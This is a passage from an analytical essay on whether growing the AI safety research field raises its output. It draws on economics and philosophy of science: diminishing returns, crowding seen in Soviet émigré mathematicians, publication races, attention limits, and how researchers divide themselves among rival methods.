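The closest evidence comes from research on making AI more capable. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level has fallen by about two thirds each year, while staff at leading companies has grown two- or threefold. If staff numbers captured all research effort, the ratio λ/(1 − φ) would be between 1 and 1.6, several times higher than for the American economy. But research effort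 also includes computing power for experiments, and a high ratio could mean that people duplicate little, that ideas aren't getting much harder to find, or both. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily researchers and computing power can substitute for each other, but leaves estimating λ and φ to later work.

### When a year of work is worth most

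If λ is below 1, progress depends on when people work as well as how many there are. A hundred people working for ten years and two hundred working for five both put in 1,000 person-years, but at a λ of 0.75 the smaller group achieves 19% more. At 0.2, it achieves 74% more. Steps that must come in order also favour the smaller group, since nine years of such steps can't be completed in five, however many people work on them.

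In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord weighed the need to do some steps in order against other reasons for working early or late on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. He called this need "serial depth" and compared it to building a skyscraper, where builders have to finish one storey before starting the next. He was least sure of this factor. The business examples he knew suggested a head start of only a couple of years, and he couldn't say how this compared with the danger of spending those years on the wrong problem.

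That danger was his main argument for waiting. The further off a threat is, the less people know about what form it will take, so someone who starts now may work on the wrong risk, or on something others would have done anyway. Ord called this nearsightedness and thought it could easily make specific research worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later. If he was right, avoiding duplication was a poor reason to begin such research in 2014, because even a 74% gain would not make up for a tenfold loss.

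Ord listed other kinds of work that were worth more early: changing a mistaken course, improving one's own skills or organisation, and recruiting. An hour spent building a movement early might well produce a hundred hours of work later, but only until the most easily interested people had joined. He warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. He advised concentrating on these three kinds of work for the next decade and leaving most research on specific risks until afterwards, except research that would show whether a risk was real or make the subject respectable.

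Ord's advice depended on when he expected the risk to arrive. He cited a survey in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among leading researchers, and concluded that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. Twelve years have passed, and many people now expect such systems much sooner. His reasoning therefore favours more direct research today than it did in 2014. Nearsightedness is also a weaker objection now, because researchers can experiment on AI systems that already do some of the things they worry about. But with less time left, any steps that must come in order are harder to fit in.

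### Can person-years be added up?

The 2026 forum post *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates how much work the field has left by comparing it with past projects in person-years. Its comparisons come from a difficulty scale by Chris Olah of Anthropic, which runs from trivial to impossible.

| Project | Person-years | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe | 15,000–30,000 | about 200 years |
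| Rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme | 3.3–3.7 million | 69 years |
| P versus NP, an unsolved problem in mathematics | 3,000–6,000 | 55 years |
| AI safety | 3,600–27,000 | 25 years |

The post's author then asked how far the finished projects had got after the same amount of work. After 3,600 person-years, around 1870, steam engines had safety valves and physicists knew the first two laws of thermodynamics, though most of the detailed work lay ahead. After 27,000 person-years, the engines were more or less safe. Rocketry went from 3,600 to 27,000 person-years between 1945 and 1954, when missiles could fly 200 miles and most informed people would have expected a Moon landing to take decades or generations. AI safety seemed to the author less advanced than steam engine safety had been and more advanced than rocketry had been, so alignment is probably harder than steam engine safety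 and easier than Apollo.

The numbers are rough estimates from language models. For AI safety, one estimate from Claude Opus was 5,300–8,700 person-years and one from ChatGPT was 12,000–26,000, and the author couldn't find a clear reason for the difference. The main difficulty, which better counts wouldn't remove, is that a person-year means something different in each project. Boiler inspectors account for 10,000 to 20,000 of the person-years on steam engines, and the scientists who developed thermodynamics for only 500 to 1,200. Without the inspectors, steam engine safety took 2,600 to 9,500 person-years, and AI safety may already have had more than that.

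In rocketry, the early pioneers put in perhaps 300 person-years over more than four decades, and almost all the rest of the work came after 1958. Once engineers knew roughly how to build a large rocket, the American government could speed up the work by hiring hundreds of thousands of people, which would hardly have been useful in 1910. P versus NP may still be at that early stage. It has had fewer person-years than steam engine safety, and the post argues that it would be hard to employ many more people on it because few are able to do the work. The finished projects are also a biased sample. When a reader of Soares's post cited famous successes as evidence that the efforts of brilliant people do add up, another reader pointed to large programmes that failed, including Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and the nuclear-powered spacecraft Project Orion.

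Under the formula for idea production, person-years can be added together only if λ is 1. The stock of knowledge then depends only on the total number of person-years so far, whatever the value of φ, so 50 people working for 200 years produce as much as 400 people working for 25. If λ is below 1, the longer period is better, by a factor of 1.7 when λ is 0.75 and 5.3 when it is 0.2. In that case, comparing AI safety with steam engines by person-years makes AI safety, with its 25 years, look further along than it is.

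The post's forecast also assumes that progress is proportional to person-years. Its author guesses that alignment is 10% to 20% done and calculates that, starting from 10%, five more years of the field growing by 20% a year would bring alignment to about 25%, while growth of 50% a year would bring it to about 40%. The table repeats the calculation with lower values of λ, for a field that has grown by 20% a year throughout its 25 years and whose work is now 10% done.

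| λ | Done after five more years at 20% growth | At 50% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 14% |

The author wants the field to more than double its growth rate. At a λ of 1, that adds 15 percentage points in five years. At 0.75 it adds about seven, which may still be well worth the money, and at 0.2 it adds less than one.

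## Competition for jobs, money and readers

Two researchers who work on different questions can still compete with each other. They may apply for the same post, ask the same foundation for money, or hope that the same few senior people will read their papers. If the supply of jobs, money and readers doesn't grow with the field, each newcomer leaves less for everyone else, an effect economists call crowding.

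Suppose N researchers share an amount F of something they need, such as grant money, and each produces

a(F/N)^θ

where a is a constant and θ measures how much a researcher's output depends on the size of the share. If F is fixed, the scaling exponent β is 1 − θ. If F grows in proportion to N^g, β is 1 − θ(1 − g). The table uses a θ of 0.25, which means that a researcher whose share halves produces 16% less.

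| What happens to F when the field doubles | g | β | Output per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 0 | 0.75 | down 16% |
| Grows by 41% | 0.5 | 0.875 | down 8% |
| Doubles | 1 | 1 | the same |
| Grows 2.8-fold | 1.5 | 1.125 | up 9% |

In the last row, growth makes each researcher more productive because it brings in more money per person. That could happen if governments fund a subject only once enough people work on it. If the extra money comes from a rich donor who would have given it without the growth, it isn't a network effect.

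Unlike money, a post usually can't be divided. Suppose 200 people compete for 100 posts that previously had only 100 applicants, and that ability varies with a standard deviation of 20% of the average. If employers can pick the better half, the people they hire produce about 16% more than the original hundred did. The other hundred produce nothing, so output per member of the community falls by 42%. This is still a good result for a funder who pays only for the posts, provided that the rejected applicants could not have done more useful work elsewhere.

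### Soviet mathematicians in America

The collapse of the Soviet Union shows what can happen when strong researchers suddenly join a field with few spare posts. For most of the twentieth century, Soviet mathematicians had little contact with the West. The authorities opened their letters and required them to get special permission to publish abroad. The two groups came to specialise in different areas. In the late 1980s, American mathematicians published about three times as many papers overall as Soviet mathematicians did, but for every American paper on integral equations there were 1.4 Soviet ones, while in statistics there were only 0.06.

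After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, and 336 of them settled in the United States. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) compared the publications of 29,392 established American mathematicians before and after the newcomers arrived. The newcomers added only about 1% to the headcount, but they published an average of 27 papers each from 1992 to 2008, compared with seven for the Americans.

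Borjas and Doran scored each American mathematician by how closely their fields before 1990 correlated with those of Soviet mathematicians. People with high scores had the most to learn from the newcomers and faced the most competition from them. After 1992, an American whose work overlapped perfectly with Soviet work published 0.13 fewer papers a year than one whose work was uncorrelated with it. Over 17 years that comes to 2.2 papers, about a third of the American average.

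Few people overlapped that much. The average American thesis adviser had a correlation of 0.09, which implies a loss of only about 3%. The result held when Borjas and Doran let each field have its own trend, so it probably isn't due to Soviet-style fields becoming less popular.

Americans did learn from the Soviet mathematicians. Persi Diaconis of Harvard told the *New York Times* in 1990 that he expected a Soviet visitor to help him solve a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. The share of American citations that went to Soviet research roughly tripled. But the benefit of these ideas was evidently smaller than the harm from competition, at least for the Americans whose work overlapped most with Soviet research.

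Young mathematicians suffered most. Perfect overlap raised the yearly chance that an American would stop publishing by about half, and by much more for those in their first ten years. Younger mathematicians were also about ten percentage points more likely to move if their department hired an émigré, and those who left such departments typically went to places that published far less. A small minority of Americans wrote papers with the émigrés. Among the Americans with the most overlap, the number of highly cited papers these co-authors produced neither fell nor rose.

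To estimate the effect on the total, Borjas and Doran used the Americans' earlier records to predict how much they would have published without the newcomers.

| Papers a year, 1992–1999 | |
|---|---|
| Predicted for the Americans | 9,482 |
| Published by the Americans | 8,875 |
| Published by the émigrés in the United States | 371 |
| Published by both groups | 9,245 |

The difference between the prediction and the combined total is within the margin of error. American mathematics gained 336 excellent researchers but, on these figures, published no more than it would have without them, as would be expected if β were about zero.

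A second prediction, for 1992 to 2008, is less discouraging. The Americans published 149 fewer papers a year than predicted, with a standard error of 167, so they may have lost nothing overall. The combined total was 284 papers a year more than predicted, also within the margin of error. The evidence that overlapping mathematicians fell behind the rest is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the total stayed the same.

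The number of posts was nearly fixed, which helps explain why the émigrés displaced other mathematicians. American departments that award PhDs employed 6,008 full-time mathematicians with doctorates in 1990–91 and only 6,147 in 1994–95. The chair of Harvard's mathematics department and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help absorb the émigrés, and all refused. When a university hired an émigré, it usually had one fewer post for someone else.

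If limited space keeps the number of papers journals print each year about the same, counting papers will show no gain even if the papers get better. Citations to the combined work were slightly above the prediction, but again within the margin of error.

Both kinds of competition seem to matter abroad too. Among the ten countries with the most mathematicians, mathematicians whose work overlapped with Soviet work lost more where more émigrés had arrived, and where mathematicians published in the same journals as foreigners. But ten countries is a very small sample. *Which Peers Matter*, which followed the mathematicians who stayed in the Soviet Union, also found strong competition between people working on the same ideas, but it found benefits when excellent researchers worked directly with others.

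### Racing to publish

Competition can also lead scientists to publish results before they are ready, because someone else may publish first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied this in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a shared database. The database scores each structure on objective measures such as resolution, the fineness of detail in the experimental data.

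Hill and Stein used what scientists already knew about each protein, such as its type and the number of earlier papers on it, to predict how many citations its structure would attract. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th. Their teams finished more than two months sooner, but the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

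Important proteins may be harder to work on. To check whether this explains the drop in quality, Hill and Stein looked at government-funded groups whose mission is to deposit a wide variety of structures. These groups care less about being first, and only about 20% of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other scientists' structures. Quality fell less steeply with importance in these groups, which suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with scientists from several fields. Participants who were led to expect strong competition said they would work faster and do fewer checks.

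Later teams usually recover most of the lost quality, but they nearly always need a new experiment to do so. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats, at about $120,000 each, have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. Many machine-learning experiments are much cheaper to repeat, so rushed work in AI safety may do less damage, as long as someone checks it.

The study compares important questions with less important ones and does not compare fields by size. As with duplicated work, growth makes racing worse only if the number of researchers rises faster than the number of attractive questions.

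The harm also depends on how much value a paper loses when a rival publishes first. Suppose another month of checking would make a paper 10% more valuable, and each rival has a 5% chance of publishing first during that month. If a paper that comes second is worth nothing, the extra month is worthwhile with one rival but not with three. If it keeps 80% of its value, even three rivals reduce the paper's expected value by only about 3%, so the extra month is well worthwhile.

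Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that the winners of real races get more attention, but the losers are only 2.6% less likely to publish. Scientists might take more care if they knew how little they usually lose by coming second.

### How fixed are posts, money and computing power in AI safety?

The number of jobs has been much less fixed in AI safety than in American mathematics. McAleese's count of technical AI safety researchers doubled between 2022 and 2025, while the mathematics departments grew by about 2% in four years. A new AI safety organisation can open as soon as someone funds it, so its jobs don't depend on professors retiring. Unlike the Soviet émigrés, most newcomers to AI safety are less experienced than the people already there, so they compete mainly with one another.

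This competition also takes up applicants' time. If each of the 2,203 applications for MATS's summer 2026 programme took ten hours, applicants spent a total of about 12 years of full-time work on them, or roughly five weeks for each of the 126 places. That is tolerable for a programme that may start a career, but if the number of places doesn't change, the time spent per place rises in proportion to the number of applicants.

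Funding has grown, but it depends on a few decisions. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them. If one researcher costs $200,000 a year, this would pay for 200 researchers for a year, a third of McAleese's technical headcount for 2025. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million that offers grants of up to £1 million.

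Neither budget rises automatically when more people apply. A funder who receives twice as many good proposals as expected can spend more or reject half of them. So g could be close to 1 one year and close to 0 the next. Someone who estimates β from a few good years would be too optimistic about years when funders run short of money.

Researchers outside the large AI companies mostly have to buy or borrow computing power, so their access depends largely on money. Inside the companies, the supply is more or less fixed in any given month, and the effect of hiring depends on who shares it. If everyone at the four companies in Glass.ai's count shared the computing power equally, doubling the safety staff would reduce each person's share by only about 3%. If the safety teams had a fixed allocation of their own, doubling their staff would halve each safety researcher's share. A larger safety staff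 might also persuade managers to increase the allocation, though more profitable projects need the same machines.

The experienced supervisors whom employers are short of are often the same people whom everyone wants as readers.

### Attention in large fields

Competition for readers differs from competition for jobs and money because every new researcher is also a reader. Suppose each researcher writes two papers a year and reads 100. The average paper then has 50 readers, whether the field has 300 members or 3,000. But the share of the field's papers that each person reads falls from 17% to less than 2%.

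The attention of particular people is much more limited. Suppose twenty senior researchers largely decide which ideas the field takes up, and each reads 100 papers a year. In the field of 300, the average paper has about three readers among them. In the field of 3,000, two thirds of papers have none, even if no two of the twenty read the same paper. Borjas and Doran suggest that prominent researchers' attention may be a basic limit on the growth of knowledge, since new work enters a field only if they give it their time.

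Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, looked for signs of such a limit in 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 and the 1.8 billion citations between them. They divided the papers into 241 subjects and measured a field's size by the number of papers published in it each year. They expected new ideas to do badly in large fields for two reasons. Overloaded readers judge a new paper by how it relates to famous ones, so they give unfamiliar ideas less attention. New ideas also compete with one another, so none holds people's attention long enough to spread.

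Citations did become more concentrated as fields grew. The table gives their figures for electrical and electronic engineering.

| Papers published in the year | Citations to the top 0.1% of papers | Citations to the top 1% | Citations to the bottom 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

The most-cited papers also stayed at the top for longer in larger fields. Chu and Evans compared each subject's list of its 50 most-cited papers from one year to the next. The correlation between the two rankings was about 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000. In the largest fields, the most-cited papers received as many citations as the year before, on average, while papers just outside the top 1% received about 17% fewer.

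New papers in larger fields were less likely ever to reach the top 0.1%, but those that did got there faster. Among papers published in 1980, the typical successful paper took about nine years in a field with 1,000 papers a year, but less than one year in a field with 100,000. Papers in large fields therefore seem not to become famous gradually.

Older fields also tend to be larger, so age could be the cause. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, describe how a young field might try many approaches, settle on a good one, and grow as a result. Their analyses can't rule this out, although size still mattered after they controlled for time. They also found that experienced scientists cited the most famous papers more as their field grew. This fits the idea that readers are overloaded, since these scientists had learned the subject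 when it was smaller.

### What citations can't tell us

A high citation count may reflect the importance of a paper's topic or the fame of its author instead of the quality of the work, as Hill and Stein point out. It may also mean only that the paper is useful. The most-cited paper in molecular biology, which Chu and Evans themselves mention, describes a way to measure the amount of protein in a sample. It came out in 1976 and has topped the list every year since 1982, even though the field has kept advancing.

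Part of the greater stability in large fields may also be statistical. A paper with an expected nine citations a year will often get six or twelve by chance, which is enough to move it a long way up or down a citation ranking. One with an expected 900 will usually get between 870 and 930. Rankings in large fields would therefore change less from year to year even if people read and cited the same way as in small fields.

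Chu and Evans also used the original disruption index. About 49% of papers had a positive score in fields with 1,000 papers a year, compared with 13% in fields with 100,000. Huang and Xie's criticism of the index may apply here too, since papers in large fields have more earlier work to cite and perhaps longer reference lists.

These objections weaken the claim that large fields make slower progress. They do less to weaken the simpler claim that a new paper is less likely to become widely known when many others appear in the same year.

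AI safety is hard to place on this scale. By the Emerging Technology Observatory's broad definition, it produced about 6,000 papers a year, which would make it a small or medium-sized field. But its researchers also have to follow machine learning, one of the largest fields. Most of the papers competing for their attention would exist even if AI safety had never grown.

### The load on reviewers

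Some reading is compulsory because machine-learning conferences ask researchers to review one another's submissions. NeurIPS, one of the largest, received about 9,500 submissions to its main track in 2020, about 15,700 in 2024 and 21,575 in 2025. ICML, another large conference, received about 12,100 in 2025. NeurIPS accepted about 1,900 papers in 2020 and 5,290 in 2025, so conference places have grown with submissions, unlike the journal pages available to the mathematicians.

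NeurIPS 2025 had 20,518 reviewers. If each submission needed four reviews, each reviewer had to write about four. This number needn't rise as a field grows, because newcomers can review papers as well as submit them, but it rises if they submit papers before they are competent to review. Suppose it takes two years to become competent, nobody leaves, and the number of researchers grows by 38% a year, as NeurIPS submissions did in 2025. Then only about half of the researchers are competent to review, and each of those has nearly twice as many papers to review as in a field that isn't growing.

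Otherwise, beginners or machines have to do the reviewing. Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for detecting machine-written text, estimated that language models had written 21% of the roughly 75,800 reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference, a third major venue. The company has an interest in finding such text, but even half that proportion would suggest that many reviewers have more work than they are willing to do themselves.

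AI safety researchers suffer from this but do little to cause it. If 600 of them each submitted one paper to NeurIPS, they would account for less than 3% of its submissions. Halving or doubling their number would barely change the reviewers' workload.

### Flint and Linsefors on noise

In his 2021 reply to Larks, Alex Flint argued that attention was the main problem with growth. Flint wanted "depth", meaning technical work that improves our understanding of how to build beneficial AI. He thought adding researchers or research would by default make everyone less able to produce such work.

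Flint compared the field to a company that hires more staff, or a program to which people keep adding code. Important work is still possible in principle, but most people find it very hard to ignore the growing mess and are tempted to respond to it or tidy it up. The large companies we know are the ones that coped best with this, and Flint's experience of even these was dismal.

He thought the field would have to grow to have any chance of success, but he wanted it to grow slowly, as a necessary by-product of aiming for depth. In the discussion that followed, he said he was happy to help anyone who really wanted to work on AI safety, whatever their skill. He objected to using prestige to attract people, because it would bring in some with no particular interest in helping and tempt people already doing useful work to chase prestige too.

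Linda Linsefors agreed that some kinds of growth were bad, but thought a company was the wrong comparison. Someone at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had told her that he mostly didn't read other people's work, so it made no difference to him how much noise they published. She thought this was normal, especially among people interested in deep work. In her view, the main obstacle to such work for academics is the pressure to publish constantly.

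Linsefors seems right about the comparison with programming. A programmer who changes a large program has to deal with other people's code, because a mistake in one part can break another. A bad paper doesn't break anyone else's paper, and a researcher who never opens it loses nothing directly. But neither she nor Flint offers a measurement. Her evidence that researchers ignore one another is an anecdote, and Flint bases his claim that they can't on his own experience of companies and programs.

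If she is right, the harm from noise is smaller, but so is the benefit from other people's ideas. Suppose a researcher reads a fraction r of the papers that others publish. A proportion u of these are useful and save b hours each, while the rest waste c hours each. The average effect of one more paper on the researcher's time, in hours saved, is

r(ub − (1 − u)c)

Reading fewer papers reduces the time saved and the time wasted by the same proportion. Whether reading saves time overall depends on the share of papers that are useful and on how much time each paper saves or wastes. If 5% of papers are useful and save 40 hours each, and every other paper wastes one hour, each paper read saves about an hour on average. If only 2% are useful, each paper read wastes about ten minutes on average.

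For someone who reads nothing, r is zero, so neither the field's good ideas nor its bad ones affect their work. Such a person can still benefit from a larger field, for example through better tools, but gives up much of what a community is supposed to provide. If most deep work comes from such people, the size of the field does little to help or hurt it.

Growth can still harm researchers who ignore the noise. The people who award grants and jobs have to read a great deal, and if noise makes them choose badly, researchers may lose funding because of papers they never read. The pressure to publish that worried Linsefors is also likely to get worse when more people compete for a fixed number of jobs, which could reduce deep work even if everyone ignored the noise.

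### Reviews, summaries and curated forums

Researchers can do better than reading at random or not at all if somebody sorts the papers for them. Larks did this sorting for donors in yearly reviews.

Suppose a reviewer examines 1,200 papers and recommends 80% of the useful ones and 10% of the others. The table continues the previous example.

| Useful share of all papers | Useful share of recommended papers | Hours saved per paper, read at random | Hours saved per recommended paper |
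|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 1.1 | 11.1 |
| 2% | 14% | −0.2 | 4.8 |

Reading the recommended papers is well worth the time even in the noisier field, where reading at random is a waste of time. A reviewer with only moderate judgement can therefore remove most of the harm that Flint feared, but can't make up for a fall in the share of good work.

Sorting papers also takes little time per person when many people use the results. At 20 minutes a paper, sorting the 1,200 papers takes 400 hours, or 40 minutes for each member of a field of 600. A field ten times as large, with ten times as many papers, would still need 40 minutes per member. The total would rise to 4,000 hours, though, which is about a year of full-time work for two people. Somebody would have to fund that work, while one enthusiast can do it for the smaller field.

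Forums can spread this work among their readers. The Alignment Forum restricts who can post directly, and its members vote on what they read. Votes are quick and easy to collect, but they measure what readers like, which may be a familiar idea or an entertaining argument.

Any such system works worse for deep research, because its value takes long to become clear. Flint asked which work from 2012 had really advanced AI safety, and found the question extremely difficult, even with years of hindsight. A reviewer who reads papers in the month they come out will probably recognise far fewer than 80% of the deep ones.

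Chu and Evans would prefer researchers to write fewer papers. They suggest that universities stop counting publications and reward fewer, deeper ones, and that the most prestigious journals give more space to work that doesn't build on famous papers. They accept that a scientist who publishes less while others don't only damages their own career, so the change has to come from the people who hire and fund researchers. This may be easier in AI safety than in most fields, because a few organisations provide much of its money and could agree to ask applicants for their two best papers instead of a full list.

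## Agreement and variety in large communities

Competition can also help a field, because a crowded approach gives people a reason to try a different one. If 600 researchers pursue twice as many approaches as 300 did, they duplicate less of each other's work, and someone is more likely to find an approach that works. But newcomers may instead join an approach that is already popular, and the community may then settle on it before anyone has properly tested the alternatives.

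### Dividing people between two methods

Philosophers call the spread of researchers over rival approaches the division of cognitive labour. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) introduced the problem with a story about chemistry in 1787. One morning, the evidence favours the old phlogiston theory of burning over Lavoisier's new chemistry by 51% to 49%. At noon an experiment reverses these figures, and every rational chemist changes sides. Each has made a reasonable choice, but the whole community is now working on a theory that is barely ahead. It would do better if some chemists were slower to see the merits of Lavoisier's theory.

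In the 1920s and 1930s, Alexander du Toit was one of a few geologists who kept developing the theory of continental drift, even though calculations seemed to show that moving a continent would take impossibly large forces. Kitcher thought the field was better off for having him, even if he was being unreasonable.

To find the best division, Kitcher imagined chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can take X-ray pictures of it or build models and guess. If n people use a method, the chance that it succeeds is

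p(1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the chance of success with unlimited people and k measures how quickly extra people help. He assumed that at most one of the two methods can succeed. If N chemists are available, the best number to put on X-rays is

(kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

where p₁ is the value of p for X-rays and p₂ is the value for models. If the formula gives more than N, everybody should use X-rays. The table uses a p₁ of 0.5, a p₂ of 0.3 and a k of 0.05.

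| Size of field | Best division (X-rays / models) | Chance of success, best division | Chance of success, everyone on X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 / 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 20 | 15 / 5 | 33% | 32% |
| 50 | 30 / 20 | 58% | 46% |
| 100 | 55 / 45 | 74% | 50% |

Variety matters a great deal in a field of 100, though hardly at all in a field of 20. Growing from 50 people to 100 raises the chance of success by 16 percentage points if they divide themselves well among methods, but by only four if they all use X-rays. Even with the best division, this doubling increases the chance of success by only 27% in relative terms, which corresponds to a β of about 0.35. Variety makes growth more worthwhile here without making each person more productive.

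The result is different if a method needs a critical mass of people before it makes much progress. Kitcher also considered this case, using a curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Suppose 100 people are enough to get everything out of either method, and the values of p are unchanged.

| Size of field | Best division (X-rays / models) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 / 0 | 8% |
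| 50 | 50 / 0 | 25% |
| 100 | 100 / 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 100 / 100 | 80% |

Going from 25 people to 50 more than triples the chance of success, a positive network effect with a β of about 1.7. The effect disappears by the time the field has 100 people. It also depends on people working on the same method, since 50 people split equally between the two methods would have only a 12.5% chance. A small field in which every leader pursues a new direction, as Soares described, may therefore have too much variety if its approaches need a critical mass.

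### Credit for coming first

Most researchers are not assigned a method. Kitcher, and later Strevens (2003) in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argued that competition for credit can do much to spread researchers across methods. Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets the credit and those close behind get little. Strevens explains the rule as a way of allocating resources among research programmes to benefit society as much as possible.

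The field of 50 in the first table illustrates this. Suppose there is one prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. If all 50 use X-rays, each has a 0.9% chance of winning. Someone who switches to models has a 1.5% chance, even though models are less promising, because nobody else is using them. People keep switching until about 38 are using X-rays and 12 are building models, when each person has about a 1.1% chance with either method. The field then has a 56% chance of success, almost as good as the 58% that a perfect planner could achieve.

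In this example, X-rays offer each researcher the best odds, even if everyone else is using them, until the field has about 24 members. Growth beyond that size creates variety because crowding, which otherwise lowers output per head, gives some researchers a reason to switch methods.

The example assumes that people know how promising each method is and how many others are using it. In the project description *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Michael Weisberg reports that he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions of these models and got qualitatively different behaviour. They concluded that the models can't support the claim that the priority rule ensures the best division of labour.

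The first published result may also be wrong. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, argues that the case for the priority rule depends on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate, and questions those assumptions using evidence from studies of science itself. Hill and Stein's finding that races lead to worse protein structures supports his doubts. They also find that scientists who lose a race usually still publish, which raises a further doubt about the priority rule. If scientists lose little by coming second, the rule gives them little reason to leave a crowded method.

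Kitcher also assumed that everyone can recognise a correct answer when somebody finds one. This assumption is reasonable for the structure of a molecule but may not hold for a proposed solution to alignment. If it doesn't, credit goes to whatever other researchers find convincing.

### How shared results can mislead everyone

Researchers may also abandon a good method because they learn too quickly from one another. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) gives the example of four medical researchers choosing between a well-understood treatment and a new one that is in fact better. They initially put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Only the two who think it more likely than not try it. Each of their experiments has a 40% chance of making the new treatment look worse, so the chance that both do is 16%.

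If both experiments give misleading results and all four researchers see them, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%, so they all now prefer the old treatment. Using it produces no evidence about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have put the chance at 56% and tried the new treatment again.

The full model, which Zollman took from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, works in rounds:

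1. Each researcher starts with a random belief about which method is better.
2. Each uses the method they currently prefer 1,000 times. The old method works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, but the researchers know only that the new one's rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%.
3. Each sees their own results and those of their neighbours in the network, and updates their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.
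4. The rounds continue until everybody has given up the new method or everybody is more than 99.99% sure that it is better.

In Zollman's simulations, a group of ten researchers chooses the better method about 89% of the time if everyone sees everyone else's results, and about 97% of the time if they form a circle and each sees only two neighbours' results. Zollman also simulated every possible network of three to six people. Networks with more links generally settled on an answer sooner but were wrong more often, because an unlucky run of results reached everyone at once. In a network with few links, somebody usually hadn't seen those results and kept using the new method.

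Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that strong opinions, like missing links between researchers, can preserve variety long enough for better evidence to arrive. This temporary disagreement helps, but researchers who are both stubborn and poorly connected may never agree on the better method.

### The number of people and the number of links

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) repeated this model's simulations with many more settings and found that larger groups were more accurate. In the largest groups, it hardly mattered how many colleagues' results each person could see.

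| 100 researchers | Chose the better method | Average rounds to agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees everyone | 99.12% | 20 |
| Each sees two neighbours | 100% | 1,977 |

The circle avoids fewer than one mistake in a hundred and takes about a hundred times as long. Few communities would accept that exchange.

Adding researchers helps in this model partly because someone is more likely to try the new method. If half of all researchers start out in favour of it, the chance that nobody tries it is 1 in 16 in a group of four and about 1 in 1,000 in a group of ten. A larger group also collects more results in every round and, when everybody shares results, reaches an answer in fewer rounds.

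The harm from sharing results also depends on the methods being nearly equal. With ten researchers, Rosenstock and colleagues found a difference of less than two percentage points between the two networks when the new method worked 51% of the time, and no difference when it worked 52.5% of the time or more. They never found that more links gave more reliable results, but over most of the range the number of links made no difference. Zollman had written that fewer links gave more reliable results at any setting.

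If the methods are medical treatments, groups often choose the wrong one only when the mistake does little harm. If a group chooses a treatment that works 50% of the time over one that works 50.1% of the time, treatment fails for one more patient in a thousand. Mistakes in alignment may do more harm, since two approaches could look almost equally good in experiments on today's AI systems but differ greatly when applied to more capable ones.

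Even where the problem is hard enough for variety to matter, there are better ways to preserve it than hiding results. Rosenstock and colleagues recommend raising standards of evidence or having researchers keep testing options that look worse. They describe an earlier model in which people sometimes try the method they think is worse. When people do this often enough, groups that share all their results do better than groups that don't.

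As a field grows, each person also tends to follow a smaller share of it. Someone who closely follows 20 colleagues follows about 7% of a field of 300 and 3% of a field of 600. Growth by itself makes the network sparser if everyone follows a different 20, but if they all follow the same 20, bad luck or bad judgement among those few can still mislead everyone. Researchers' starting beliefs also need to be independent. A hundred newcomers who take their views from the same five mentors can do much more work, but they don't add many more opinions.

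### Following decisions without seeing the evidence

People in Zollman's model see one another's data, but in practice they often see only others' decisions, such as which project a respected colleague joined or which proposal a funder accepted. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025), a review of this kind of research, describes what can go wrong when people see only decisions.

Economists use the term "information cascade" for a situation in which people follow earlier choices regardless of their own evidence. For example, people might take turns guessing whether a bag contains more red or more blue marbles. Each person draws three marbles in private, then announces a guess after hearing the earlier ones. If the first three people say red and the fourth draws two blue marbles and one red, it makes sense for the fourth to say red too, because the first speaker must have drawn at least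 two reds, which already cancels out the fourth person's evidence. Everyone after that reasons in the same way, so their own draws no longer affect what they say.

A simpler version shows how this affects a large group. Suppose each person's private evidence points to the right answer 60% of the time, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes by their own evidence. Once one answer is ahead by two announcements, everyone else follows. The group settles on the wrong answer about 31% of the time, whether 50 or 5,000 people come later. If 100 people pooled their evidence instead, most of it would point to the right answer about 98% of the time.

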